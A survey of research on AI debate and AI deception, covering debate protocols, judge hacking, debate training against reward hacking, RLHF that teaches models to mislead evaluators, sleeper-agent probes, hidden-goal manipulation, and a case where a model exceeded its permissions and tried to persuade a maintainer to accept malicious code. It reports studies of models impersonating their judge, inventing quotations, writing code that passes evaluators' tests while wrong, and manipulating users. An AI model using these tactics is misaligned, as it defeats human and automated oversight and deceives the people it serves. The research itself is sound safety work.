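A prover who claims a bare majority needs only one lie, which is hard to find. One who claims a two-thirds majority needs many, and a few checks will probably expose one. Li and colleagues measure an argument's fragility by a number ρ, which is about 4 for the two-thirds majority and 100 for the chain. If the debate goes through d stages before the human judge checks a claim, the chance of catching a liar in one run is at least

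1 / ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and three stages, each run has a one in 64 chance of catching the dishonest debater, so a few hundred runs would almost certainly do so. Checking everything would mean examining 99³, or about 970,000, claims. With ρ = 100, the chance per run drops to one in a million.

The new protocol works for the same problems as prover-estimator debate but gives the stronger guarantee that honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, each dishonest strategy has some winning reply, but that reply may depend on the strategy in a complicated way, and honesty wins only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also proved that the new protocol is optimal for each individual problem, meaning that the resources it needs cannot grow more slowly unless it uses some knowledge of how human judgments work.

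The drawback is that a prover with a fragile argument loses even when its conclusion is true. Li and colleagues regard this as reasonable, because nobody should trust a conclusion that depends on dozens of uncertain human judgments all being right. But some true conclusions may have no sturdier argument, and the protocol doesn't help with those.

Guan and Hou tried to train models on prover-estimator debate, using questions about long reading passages. The debaters exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges instead of learning to argue truthfully. Guan and Hou conclude that training can fail to find a good strategy even when one exists in theory. But their model had only a billion parameters, and before training it sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the experiment provides little evidence about how capable models would behave.

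### Winning honestly while steering the judge

Even a protocol that always produced the right verdict would leave the winner some freedom in how to argue for it. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different sets of true statements can support the same correct conclusion. A debater can pursue a second aim by choosing which of them to present, how to frame them and in what order.

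In a debate about whether a type of drug lowers blood pressure, which it does, the honest debater could win by accurately citing only trials of one company's version. The judge would reach the right verdict but also come away with a favourable view of the company. The other debater would have little reason to object, since objecting would not change who wins. This resembles paltering, except that the verdict is correct.

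Holland and colleagues analysed a form of debate in which one side reports a long series of probabilities and the other can challenge any of them. The judge accepts a challenged report if it is close enough to the truth, so a debater can nudge every report slightly in a chosen direction without losing. Each nudge conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Similarly, a coin that lands heads 51% of the time looks fair over ten tosses, but its bias is clear over 100,000.

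One proposed defense is to check reports over several rounds for a consistent lean, which leaves less room for this strategy but gives the judge more work. The analysis is purely mathematical. It measures how much a transcript reveals about a hidden subject, not whether people's beliefs change, and nobody has yet tested such a debater on human judges.

### Judges that miss a good rebuttal

Finding the flaw is not enough if the judge does not recognise it. Experiments on this often use a weaker language model as the judge, because it can decide far more cases than people can. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgments from models and far fewer from people.

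*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was an early large study of this kind. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, when the judge could see the same information as the debaters, debate helped little compared with asking the judge directly, and it could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model.

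The 2024 study also examined 24 debates that its strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had decided wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, and the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use that information. The other 12 were about common misconceptions, and the judge usually went wrong because the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater interpreted it in its own favour.

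Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) investigated when a judge does benefit from debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem and argued for it. In the debate condition, the same model also acted as a critic, saying whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was right. The strong model was never assigned a position to defend, so its wrong solutions were ordinary errors rather than deliberate attempts to mislead.

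The next table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which weights performance on right and wrong solutions equally. It also shows how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Change in score from debate | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
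| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

(With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points.)

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tested what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of checking it. The two conditions held or failed together in all five pairs, so the study cannot show which matters more. But a judge that stops checking when given a critic would be especially vulnerable to a dishonest one.

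Most of the improvement came from catching wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, debate reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic's first statement was enough to produce this benefit, and later rebuttals changed almost no verdicts.

### Why model judges gained so little from debates about facts

Carro and colleagues also gave models the claims about little-known science and technology that debate had helped people judge more accurately. Claude Opus 4.5 again argued both sides.

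| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise in accuracy for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a small openly available model, were statistically significant. The other two small models also became less accurate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the larger models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so the honest debater could tell them little that was new, while the dishonest one could still cause doubt. In the experiments with hidden stories, by contrast, the judge could not know the answer in advance.

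The researchers instructed some judges to hold a false general view of the subject, to imitate people with mistaken beliefs. These judges' accuracy after debate rose from 4% to 20% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but fell from 17% to 6% for GPT-5.2 and from 13% to 8% for Claude Sonnet 4. The instructions told them both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if they heard strong reasons, so some may have kept a false answer because they were playing the part, not because they found the lie convincing.

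A further weakness appeared when three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate as a panel of judges. An outnumbered judge who was right gave way 26% of the time, while one who was wrong switched to the right answer only 18% of the time. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models and given different personalities, these rates were 11% and 28%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Because the researchers varied the models and the personalities together, they cannot say which kind of diversity helped.

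### Training both sides to win

None of those experiments trained the debaters, so they could not show what happens as the dishonest debater improves. Khan and colleagues came closer by selecting the most persuasive of several arguments, which made model judges more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, then trained debaters on questions about stories, assigning them the wrong answer half the time. Judges were 4 percentage points more accurate after the training, so in this experiment it helped debaters slightly more when they argued for the right answer. Training a lone consultant to be convincing brought no such improvement.

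*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested a more realistic form of training, in which nobody tells a model which answer to defend. Reward hacking means learning to exploit errors in whatever assigns the reward, instead of doing the task. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), another AI model acts as judge and assigns the reward. The experiment used competition-style mathematics problems whose answers the researchers knew but kept out of the training.

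In the baseline, a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a solution, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether its final answer was right. The judge voted eight times, and the solver's reward r was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge voted and received a reward of

1 − r.

Without a critic, the solver soon learned to fool the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed and inserted commentary written as if it came from the judge. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

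With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver did not develop the same tricks. The solver's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate how certain the two-point gain is, because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. Developers who lack an answer key cannot tell when a model has started to fool its judge, so they would not know when to stop training.

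Debate did not make the critic honest, however. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, because it was rewarded only for objections that the judge accepted. Without a word limit, the critic's answers grew much longer and it won almost every time, since the judge favoured longer answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but also left the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training will lead players to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

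When the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and keeping its answers under 50 words, the critic behaved worse. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply restored much of the lost accuracy. Elasky and colleagues found rebuttals unnecessary, but their critics were free to agree with the solver and had not been trained with rewards for winning. Rebuttals probably matter more when the critic may be lying.

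Another test helps distinguish instructed deception from deception that training rewards. The researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but training gradually overrode the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. The solver's accuracy climbed to about the same peak as before. Telling the critic to mislead had a more lasting effect. With the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors throughout training, although the solver's accuracy still rose.

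The study also suggests a limit on how far the truth can help. In a separate experiment, the researchers used the answer key to reward the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic improved slowly, though it could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for that alone. Getting a weak judge to accept the truth takes a different skill from knowing it, and an untruthful critic has the easier task of finding something the judge will fall for.

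### Exploiting the judge's mistakes

Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also used mathematics problems and a weaker model as judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections, and the judge became easier to fool as training went on. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the model, leaving it little to learn about solving or criticising them. Wells and colleagues had also limited the length of the model's reasoning.

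The two results conflict less than they seem to, since in both the solver improved and the critic became less honest. The main difference is that the judge's verdicts remained reliable in only one of them. Word limits and a harder task may explain this difference.

The same problem can arise without a critic. Zhou (2026) argues in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* that it affects models trained on their own judgments, because a model's judgment of an answer it has just seen is not a reliable sign of whether the answer is correct.

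Voudouris and colleagues (2026) call this judge hacking. According to Carro and colleagues, their paper shows in theory that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win. This undermines the second condition of the original argument. Random errors tend to cancel out over many debates, but a debater can steer every dispute towards a type of question that the judge reliably gets wrong. Voudouris and colleagues suggest juries whose members make different mistakes. Adding judges who share an error would not help, which fits Carro and colleagues' finding that larger panels of identical models were no more accurate.

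Human judges have exploitable weaknesses too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, added four rhetorical techniques to AI-written debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. One side argued for the real culprit and the other for an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers rewrote one side's later speeches to repeat an early point of emphasis, include logical fallacies, use technical jargon or run longer. They rewrote the honest side's speeches in half of the altered debates and the dishonest side's in the other half.

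Each of the 369 participants read one debate and chose a culprit, earning a small bonus if they were right. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). A debater would therefore win about 17 points more often when only it used a technique than when only its opponent did. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, highest for greater length, but none was statistically significant on its own.

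The techniques make verdicts depend less on the evidence, but they do not favour lies as such, because they helped the honest side as well as the dishonest one. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, so part of their effect may have come from content rather than length. The study used only four stories, and at most one side used the techniques in each debate. Trained debaters would presumably both learn them, and the effects might then partly cancel out.

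Liu and colleagues kept an altered debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges towards the side using the technique and moved none away from it. This screening probably made the techniques look stronger than they otherwise would have. It was also a mild version of training, which keeps whatever works on the judge. The rhetoric selected for its effect on models also swayed people.

### From model judges to people

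Models and people evidently share some weaknesses, such as a preference for longer arguments, but debate does not necessarily help them equally, or at all. When people and models judged Claude Opus 4.5's arguments about the same set of claims, people became significantly more accurate and most models did not. Testing only models would have led to the wrong conclusion about people.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), warns that model judges are likely to be poor substitutes for people on subjective questions, where the judge's existing opinions matter most. A model told to hold a belief is also a weak imitation of a person who has held it for years and might be embarrassed to give it up.

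Results with model judges may also not carry over to people, because the judges often resemble the debaters. Kenton and colleagues note that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, while a person judging a far more capable AI might fail in quite different ways. A debater could fool Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite by pretending to be the judge, but few people would mistake a debater's text for their own verdict. People may also have weaknesses that no model judge would reveal.

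Model judges are more useful for studying how training changes debaters. Training requires far more debates than people could judge, and a reward for winning will favour anything that sways the judge, whether the judge is a person or a model. Kenton and colleagues add that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next. If they do, experiments with model judges test the method of supervision that developers actually use, and it matters less how people would have judged the same arguments.

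## How planted deceptions compare with what AI systems produce on their own

Most of the false arguments in these experiments exist because a researcher asked for them. How far the results apply to ordinary use depends on two quantities from the accuracy formula: d, the share of an AI's arguments that are deceptive, and F, the share of deceptive arguments that people accept. Multiplying them gives the share of all arguments that deceive someone:

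d × F.

Experimenters choose how many of the arguments are lies, so they can measure only how often people accept those lies. Suppose half the arguments in an experiment are lies and people accept 60% of them, so that 30% of all arguments deceive people. If an everyday assistant lied in 2% of its answers and users accepted 80% of those lies, 1.6% of its answers would deceive people. The experiment would overstate how often people are deceived almost twentyfold, but understate how convincing each lie was.

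The table gives a rough judgment of how each way of making a deception distorts the two quantities.

| How the deception arises | Example | How often people would meet it | How convincing it would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes text on request and researchers filter it | Danry and colleagues | Overstated | Understated, because GPT-3 is an old model |
| Researchers tell a model to lie | Jones and colleagues | Overstated | Probably understated, because the model cannot choose its lie |
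| Researchers remove a model's safety training and tell it to lie | Costello and colleagues, first study | Overstated, except for a propagandist's targets | About right for models of that generation |
| Researchers optimise a debater against a judge | Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues | Overstated | Understated, if developers optimise harder |
| Researchers give a model a hidden goal but tell it not to deceive | Akbulut and colleagues | Overstated, except for assistants with something to sell | About right for such assistants |
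| Researchers train a model only to win approval | Wen and colleagues | Probably overstated, because of flaws in the training | Unclear, because the models were small but the evaluators were short of time |

### Lies made to order

Researchers who filter a model's output show participants better lies than the model usually writes. Danry and colleagues picked from five explanations of each kind per headline, and Khan and colleagues picked from 16 versions of each argument. If persuasiveness follows a bell curve and the selector always picks the most persuasive text, the pick will average about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean with five options and about 1.8 with 16. The real gains were probably smaller, especially for Danry and colleagues, who ranked texts by relevance and repetition rather than by persuasiveness.

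Filtering therefore exaggerates how convincing a model's casual mistakes are, but not how convincing propaganda is, because a propagandist would filter too. Training also selects from a model's attempts, and it draws on far more than 16.

When researchers tell a model to lie, they usually also tell it which lie to tell. The adviser used by Jones and colleagues sometimes had to defend an answer that simple arithmetic refutes, as with the sourdough starter. A system that deceived people to reach a goal could choose lies that are hard to check and build a good track record by answering honestly the rest of the time. Assigned lies are therefore probably easier to resist than those a capable deceiver would choose. However, permission to invent evidence, which few ordinary operators would give, makes assigned lies harder to resist.

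In the one direct comparison, by Costello and colleagues, removing safety training made little difference, but the ordinary GPT-4o they tested already lied on request. Removing it might matter much more for GPT-5.2, which usually would not promote conspiracy theories.

Optimising a debater against a judge produces the tricks closest to those that large-scale training might produce, but which tricks emerge depends on the judge. The debates with human judges used debaters that hadn't been trained against people, so these debates provide little evidence about the tricks such training would produce.

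### How persuasive current models are

Many of the deceptions came from models less capable than newer ones. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) sums up two years of research by the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI. The institute has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants. It concludes that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

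The main evidence comes from four preregistered experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than the winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their issues, researched them in advance and could win £1,000. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that on policy issues the AI moved views about five points further than the debaters and canvassers did. In a separate test with real money, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate to Save the Children.

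The experts also received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at key moments. They still lost to the AI, except when the researchers limited it to human writing speed and message length, which produced a tie. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more information faster. Experiments that show people a sentence or two of AI-written text leave out most of that advantage, so they probably understate what a current model could do in conversation.

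None of this measures deception directly, because an expert persuader doesn't have to say anything false. But in a talk titled *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports that AI systems also beat humans at deception.

Most of the deception experiments also used models as their developers released them. Simon (2026) points out in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that further training for persuasion mattered more than model size in the large British study of political persuasion. An operator who did this training could probably build a model that deceives people more effectively than those used in the experiments.

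### A hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive

A model may mislead people without being told to lie if it has a goal of steering them one way. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind set up this situation with Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies of 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The three tasks were to consider a public policy, to divide an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one, and to choose between two invented health supplements.

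Participants gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject and gave their view again. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five messages with the model, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. For half of these people, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics (explicit steering). For the other half, they gave it the same goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone (non-explicit steering).

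The next table gives the share of people who switched sides, among those who initially opposed the side that the cards or the model promoted. The shares are calculated from the published counts.

| | Cards | Model told not to deceive | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In finance and public policy, the model changed far more minds than the cards did, but instructing it to manipulate people did not significantly increase switching. Some people also acted on their new views. In the finance task, 62% of those who used the manipulative version staked bonus money on the portfolio they had chosen, as did 60% of those who used the other version and 52% of those who read cards. The model had no detectable effect on what people did in the health task.

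An assistant with a hidden goal can therefore influence people about as much without instructions to manipulate as with them, at least on some subjects. But the choices of fund and supplement had no correct answer, so the experiments measure influence and cannot show whether people ended up believing something false.

### Why more manipulation did not mean more influence

The researchers had another AI model look for eight manipulative tactics in the conversations about public policy. The manipulative version's responses contained them more than three times as often as the other version's, yet the two versions persuaded similar shares of people to switch. The simplest explanation is that both versions also gave ordinary arguments, and those led most of those people to switch.

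The tactics may also have cancelled each other out. Akbulut and colleagues found that conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, which were among the most common tactics, changed fewer minds, while those in which the model disparaged some group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media changed more. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when a person was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

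Errors in counting the tactics could also hide a real link. The AI that counted them was 95% accurate on examples labelled by experts. On harder cases, it agreed with ordinary people's labels only 57% of the time, though it agreed with experts somewhat more closely than those people did.

The count also leaves out the health task, where manipulation seems to have mattered most, because the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations. In the health task, the manipulative version got 55% of people to switch, compared with 41% for the other version, a significant difference. Nobody knows whether the frequency of tactics predicted success there.

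The model may have done worse in health than in the other subjects for several reasons. The health cards, which looked like focus-group reviews, were unusually persuasive and so harder to beat. Participants also found the model repetitive in health. They rated the version told not to deceive 2.8 out of 5 for knowledge, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in public policy. The researchers suggest that safety training on health may have made the model stick closely to the information in its instructions, so a model without that training might have been more persuasive.

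Results also varied by country. Of the 24 comparisons between India and the two Western countries, 22 were significant, while most comparisons between Britain and the United States were not. On public policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to take action or give up bonus money, although fewer of them strengthened their original belief. These comparisons combine people who talked to the model with people who read cards, so they show that the populations behaved differently, but not that AI influenced one more than another. Participants in each country also considered their own set of policies, which could account for some of the difference.

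Finally, the researchers ran policy conversations between Gemini and a model playing the participant. This time they included a version with no hidden goal that was only asked to help the simulated person decide. It used manipulative tactics in 1.9% of responses, compared with 22.3% for the version told not to deceive and 64.5% for the manipulative one. Just having a side to promote seems to make manipulation much more common. Both versions with a goal used tactics more than twice as often as they did with real people, so tests with simulated users may overstate how often real people would encounter manipulation.

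### Training a model to win approval

Wen and colleagues trained their models with RLHF, which rewards answers that people approve of, and did not give them a side to promote. A model can earn more of this reward by being right more often or by looking right more often, and the researchers tested which happened.

In the reading task, a small version of Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it with two reward models, programs that predict human approval. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the programming task, another small model wrote solutions to coding problems. People in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests.

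People then judged the answers the models gave to 250 questions per task before and after the training. The 35 readers had three minutes for each answer, and the 10 student programmers had ten minutes. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and nobody knew which version of the model had produced an answer.

| | Reading, specialised reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
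| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24.1 percentage points in the reading task with the specialised reward and by 18.3 points in programming, while the models' accuracy barely changed. Readers judging answers from the model trained with the specialised reward were wrong more than half the time.

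The results in the table also show what happened to right answers. Approved answers include right and wrong ones, and mistaken judgments consist of wrong answers that people accepted and right answers that they rejected. If the models' accuracy stayed constant, then, as a share of all answers,

rise in accepted wrong answers = (rise in approval + rise in mistaken judgments) / 2.

This gives increases of about 11, 8 and 14 points in the three columns. The share of all answers that were right and that people accepted changed by about −5, +1 and 0 points. Almost none of the extra approval went to right answers, so the training had the opposite effect of a good safeguard.

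The evaluators' comments suggest how the wrong answers became more convincing. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence looked more relevant. Recchia and colleagues had found that people often caught an AI's errors by noticing its contradictions, so this training removed one of the clues people rely on.

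In training, the programming model learned to get past people's own checks. Evaluators wrote three to five tests for a program, and some of the trained model's wrong programs passed them all, whereas the untrained model's wrong programs usually failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program fooled the evaluator although it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to see. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on their tests. An obfuscated argument has a similar effect, though here the full set of tests could still expose the flaw.

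Carelessness does not explain the results, since readers used their full three minutes with both versions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers rewarded models for being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less. This shows that the imperfect reward caused the problem, rather than training in general.

### A detector that worked only on planted deception

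Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a safeguard that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had built one to catch a "sleeper agent", a model its makers had deliberately trained to write flawed code whenever a certain trigger appeared. Given one flawed and one sound program, that probe scored the flawed one as more suspect 99.3% of the time. A similar probe did little better than guessing on programs written by the model trained for approval.

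The probe may have failed because the model had no internal signal for it to detect. A sleeper agent's behaviour depends on whether the trigger is present, so its internal activity has to reflect the trigger. A model trained for approval could write a wrong program with no internal sign that anything was wrong. Whether or not this explains the failure, success in detecting planted deception did not carry over to a model that misled people without being instructed to.

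### What a partial replication found

The experiment has since drawn serious criticism. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) and found that the reading model could seldom have learned to answer correctly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments, but the training software cut them off after 482. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed to answer the question.

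The reward models were given only the question, the two answers and the argument. Without the passage, they could score how convincing an argument sounded but not whether it was correct. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and argued for it.

They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original set-up. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned little. However, its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose, so the choice of model or the reasoning step also affected the original result.

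According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as part of the design, because real evaluators often cannot check a long source either. That is true of many human evaluators, but it does not justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. The original paper does not mention this restriction on the model.

The replication covered only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people, so it does not overturn the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. It does affect how to interpret that finding. Nobody told the reading model to mislead, but the training gave it little chance to earn its reward any other way. The result may still apply where a model cannot find the right answer and its evaluators cannot check, though it is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has an effect of this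 size.

This criticism applies less to the programming result, because the software left about two-thirds of the problem descriptions complete. But it also limited the length of the model's programs, which may have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

Other evidence supports the original claim. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. On a marketplace test, the training raised satisfaction ratings but also increased paltering, unverified claims, empty rhetoric and vague "weasel words". On questions about politics, weasel words rose by about 10% and paltering by 4%. The comparison doesn't cover whether anyone believed what the model wrote. Kenton and colleagues trained a solver that also learned to fool its judge without being instructed to, though the judge was another model. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an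 incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on users' feedback.

### A model that tried to persuade a stranger

The clearest case of unprompted deception came from a cybersecurity challenge that the AI Security Institute gave a model in the summer of 2026. The model exceeded its permissions and, among other things, tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reports the institute's finding that models from two companies had deceived people on their own initiative. According to Eastern Eye, the institute said it had not previously seen risks of autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

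This differs from the experiments in ways that matter for realism. The researchers gave the model a task that it could complete by deceiving someone, but they did not tell it to persuade anyone. The model itself chose the person and the story, and that person had not signed up for a study.

The incident shows that d is not zero for capable models working on their own, but one case cannot show how large it is. A hacking challenge also rewards getting past obstacles, so deception may be more likely there than when someone asks an assistant about their diet. The incident also does not show how often people would believe such a model, because it was only an attempt.

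### Whether the experiments understate or overstate the danger

In some ways, these experiments make AI look less dangerous than it could be. Developers train models to be honest, so a model told to lie is doing something its training discourages, and it may do it badly or not at all. GPT-5.2 often refused or changed sides, the advisers used by Jones and colleagues sometimes conceded the point, and GPT-4 lied clumsily in 2023. A model that had learned to deceive would not have these handicaps.

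Researchers can count refusals and concessions and exclude them from the results. Doing so only slightly changed the success rate of the advisers used by Jones and colleagues. Weak arguing is harder to correct for, because the results look the same as if the truth were easier to argue for.

Knowing why honest debaters win matters most for debate. If they win because the truth is easier to defend, they should keep winning as both sides improve. But if they win because models trained to be honest lie poorly, their advantage could disappear once training rewards good lying. In one experiment, training debaters on questions about stories made judges slightly more accurate, which gives some support to the first explanation. But this is only one experiment, and its debaters were far weaker than current models.

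Other features of these experiments make AI look more dangerous than it is. Experimenters force the model to lie, often let it invent evidence and sometimes keep only its best attempts. An ordinary assistant has no reason to promote a belief in chemtrails, and Gemini rarely used manipulative tactics when it had no goal to promote. When Chandna and colleagues let the model see the full passages, training it for approval made it more accurate. These objections are weaker for malicious operators, who would also order the model to lie, let it invent evidence and pick the best results.

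Tadepalli argues more broadly that AI's persuasive power is overstated, because there is no real-world evidence of the power it shows in experiments. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also thinks that AI probably does not yet out-persuade professionals outside the laboratory, but stresses how hard its current ability is to measure. Simon suggests that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. This difficulty protects voters from propaganda better than it protects someone who has asked an assistant for advice, or an evaluator whose job is to read what the AI wrote.

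The arguments for understatement are mostly about F, and those for overstatement are mostly about d, so both can be right. The experiments probably make deception look more common than it is in ordinary use, and each lie less convincing than a capable deceiver could make it. Both errors make safeguards look better than they are, because a safeguard that only makes people suspicious raises accuracy when lies are common, and people need little help to catch weak lies.

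A more direct test would collect misleading answers that models gave without being told to mislead, then mix them with planted lies and honest answers to the same questions. If people accepted both kinds of misleading answer equally often, with and without a safeguard, researchers would have better grounds for relying on planted lies.

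## Whether the questions, participants and settings are realistic

Even if the lies were realistic, experimenters would still have to choose the participants, questions and settings. They usually choose ones that make the results easy to score, and these rarely match ordinary use.

### Judges who lack a text and judges who lack ability

In the debates about science fiction stories, the judge was as capable as the debaters but could not see the story, and could have settled the question by reading it for half an hour. Scalable oversight, however, mostly concerns cases where the judge can see everything the AI sees but cannot understand it. A weak chess player, for example, can look at the same board as a grandmaster and not see why a move loses.

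Experiments that hide a text from the judge probably overstate how much debate would help people supervise an AI that reasons better than they do. A quotation can settle a dispute about a hidden story, but one more line of play may not settle a dispute about chess for a weak player. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, model judges gained consistently from debate only when a text was hidden from them.

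In their 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues hid no text and relied on the difference between Claude Opus 4.5 and people without expertise. But they acknowledge that their questions were hard because the subjects were obscure rather than because the reasoning was long. Participants could probably have settled many of them with a web search. They lacked knowledge more than ability, so the experiments still don't show what happens when a person cannot follow the argument.

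The same researchers suggest that debate may work best when the gap in ability between judge and debater is moderate. They point to model judges that became less accurate after debates, perhaps because some were too similar to the debater and others were too weak to assess its arguments. Human judges don't fit this pattern well, since they became more accurate after debates even though their gap was presumably the largest.

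The story experiments, which hide the text from the judge, resemble one real situation: an AI may have read a million lines of code that its supervisor has no time to read. The experiments apply more directly there, as long as something verifies the quotations.

### Students, crowd workers and experts

In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues tested undergraduates with an average age of about 22, who took part for course credit and were not allowed to look anything up. A doctor or engineer who checks an AI's work knows the field, can consult colleagues and is held responsible for mistakes. Experiments on students and crowd workers probably overstate how often these professionals would accept a false argument in their own field.

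The difference between experts and laypeople may be modest when experts are in a hurry. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals and then discussed their disagreements in pairs. The discussions showed that 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal. The researchers had about six minutes to read and score each proposal, and an expert who has to approve hundreds of AI outputs a day may have less. If the AI also knows more than the expert, the expert is partly in a layperson's position.

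### One session and long use

Most studies of AI persuasion introduce people to an anonymous system and measure its effect within minutes, whereas real users return to the same assistant for months. Jones and colleagues point out that short studies could therefore understate an assistant's influence if people grow to trust it or become attached to it, or overstate that influence if people learn where it fails.

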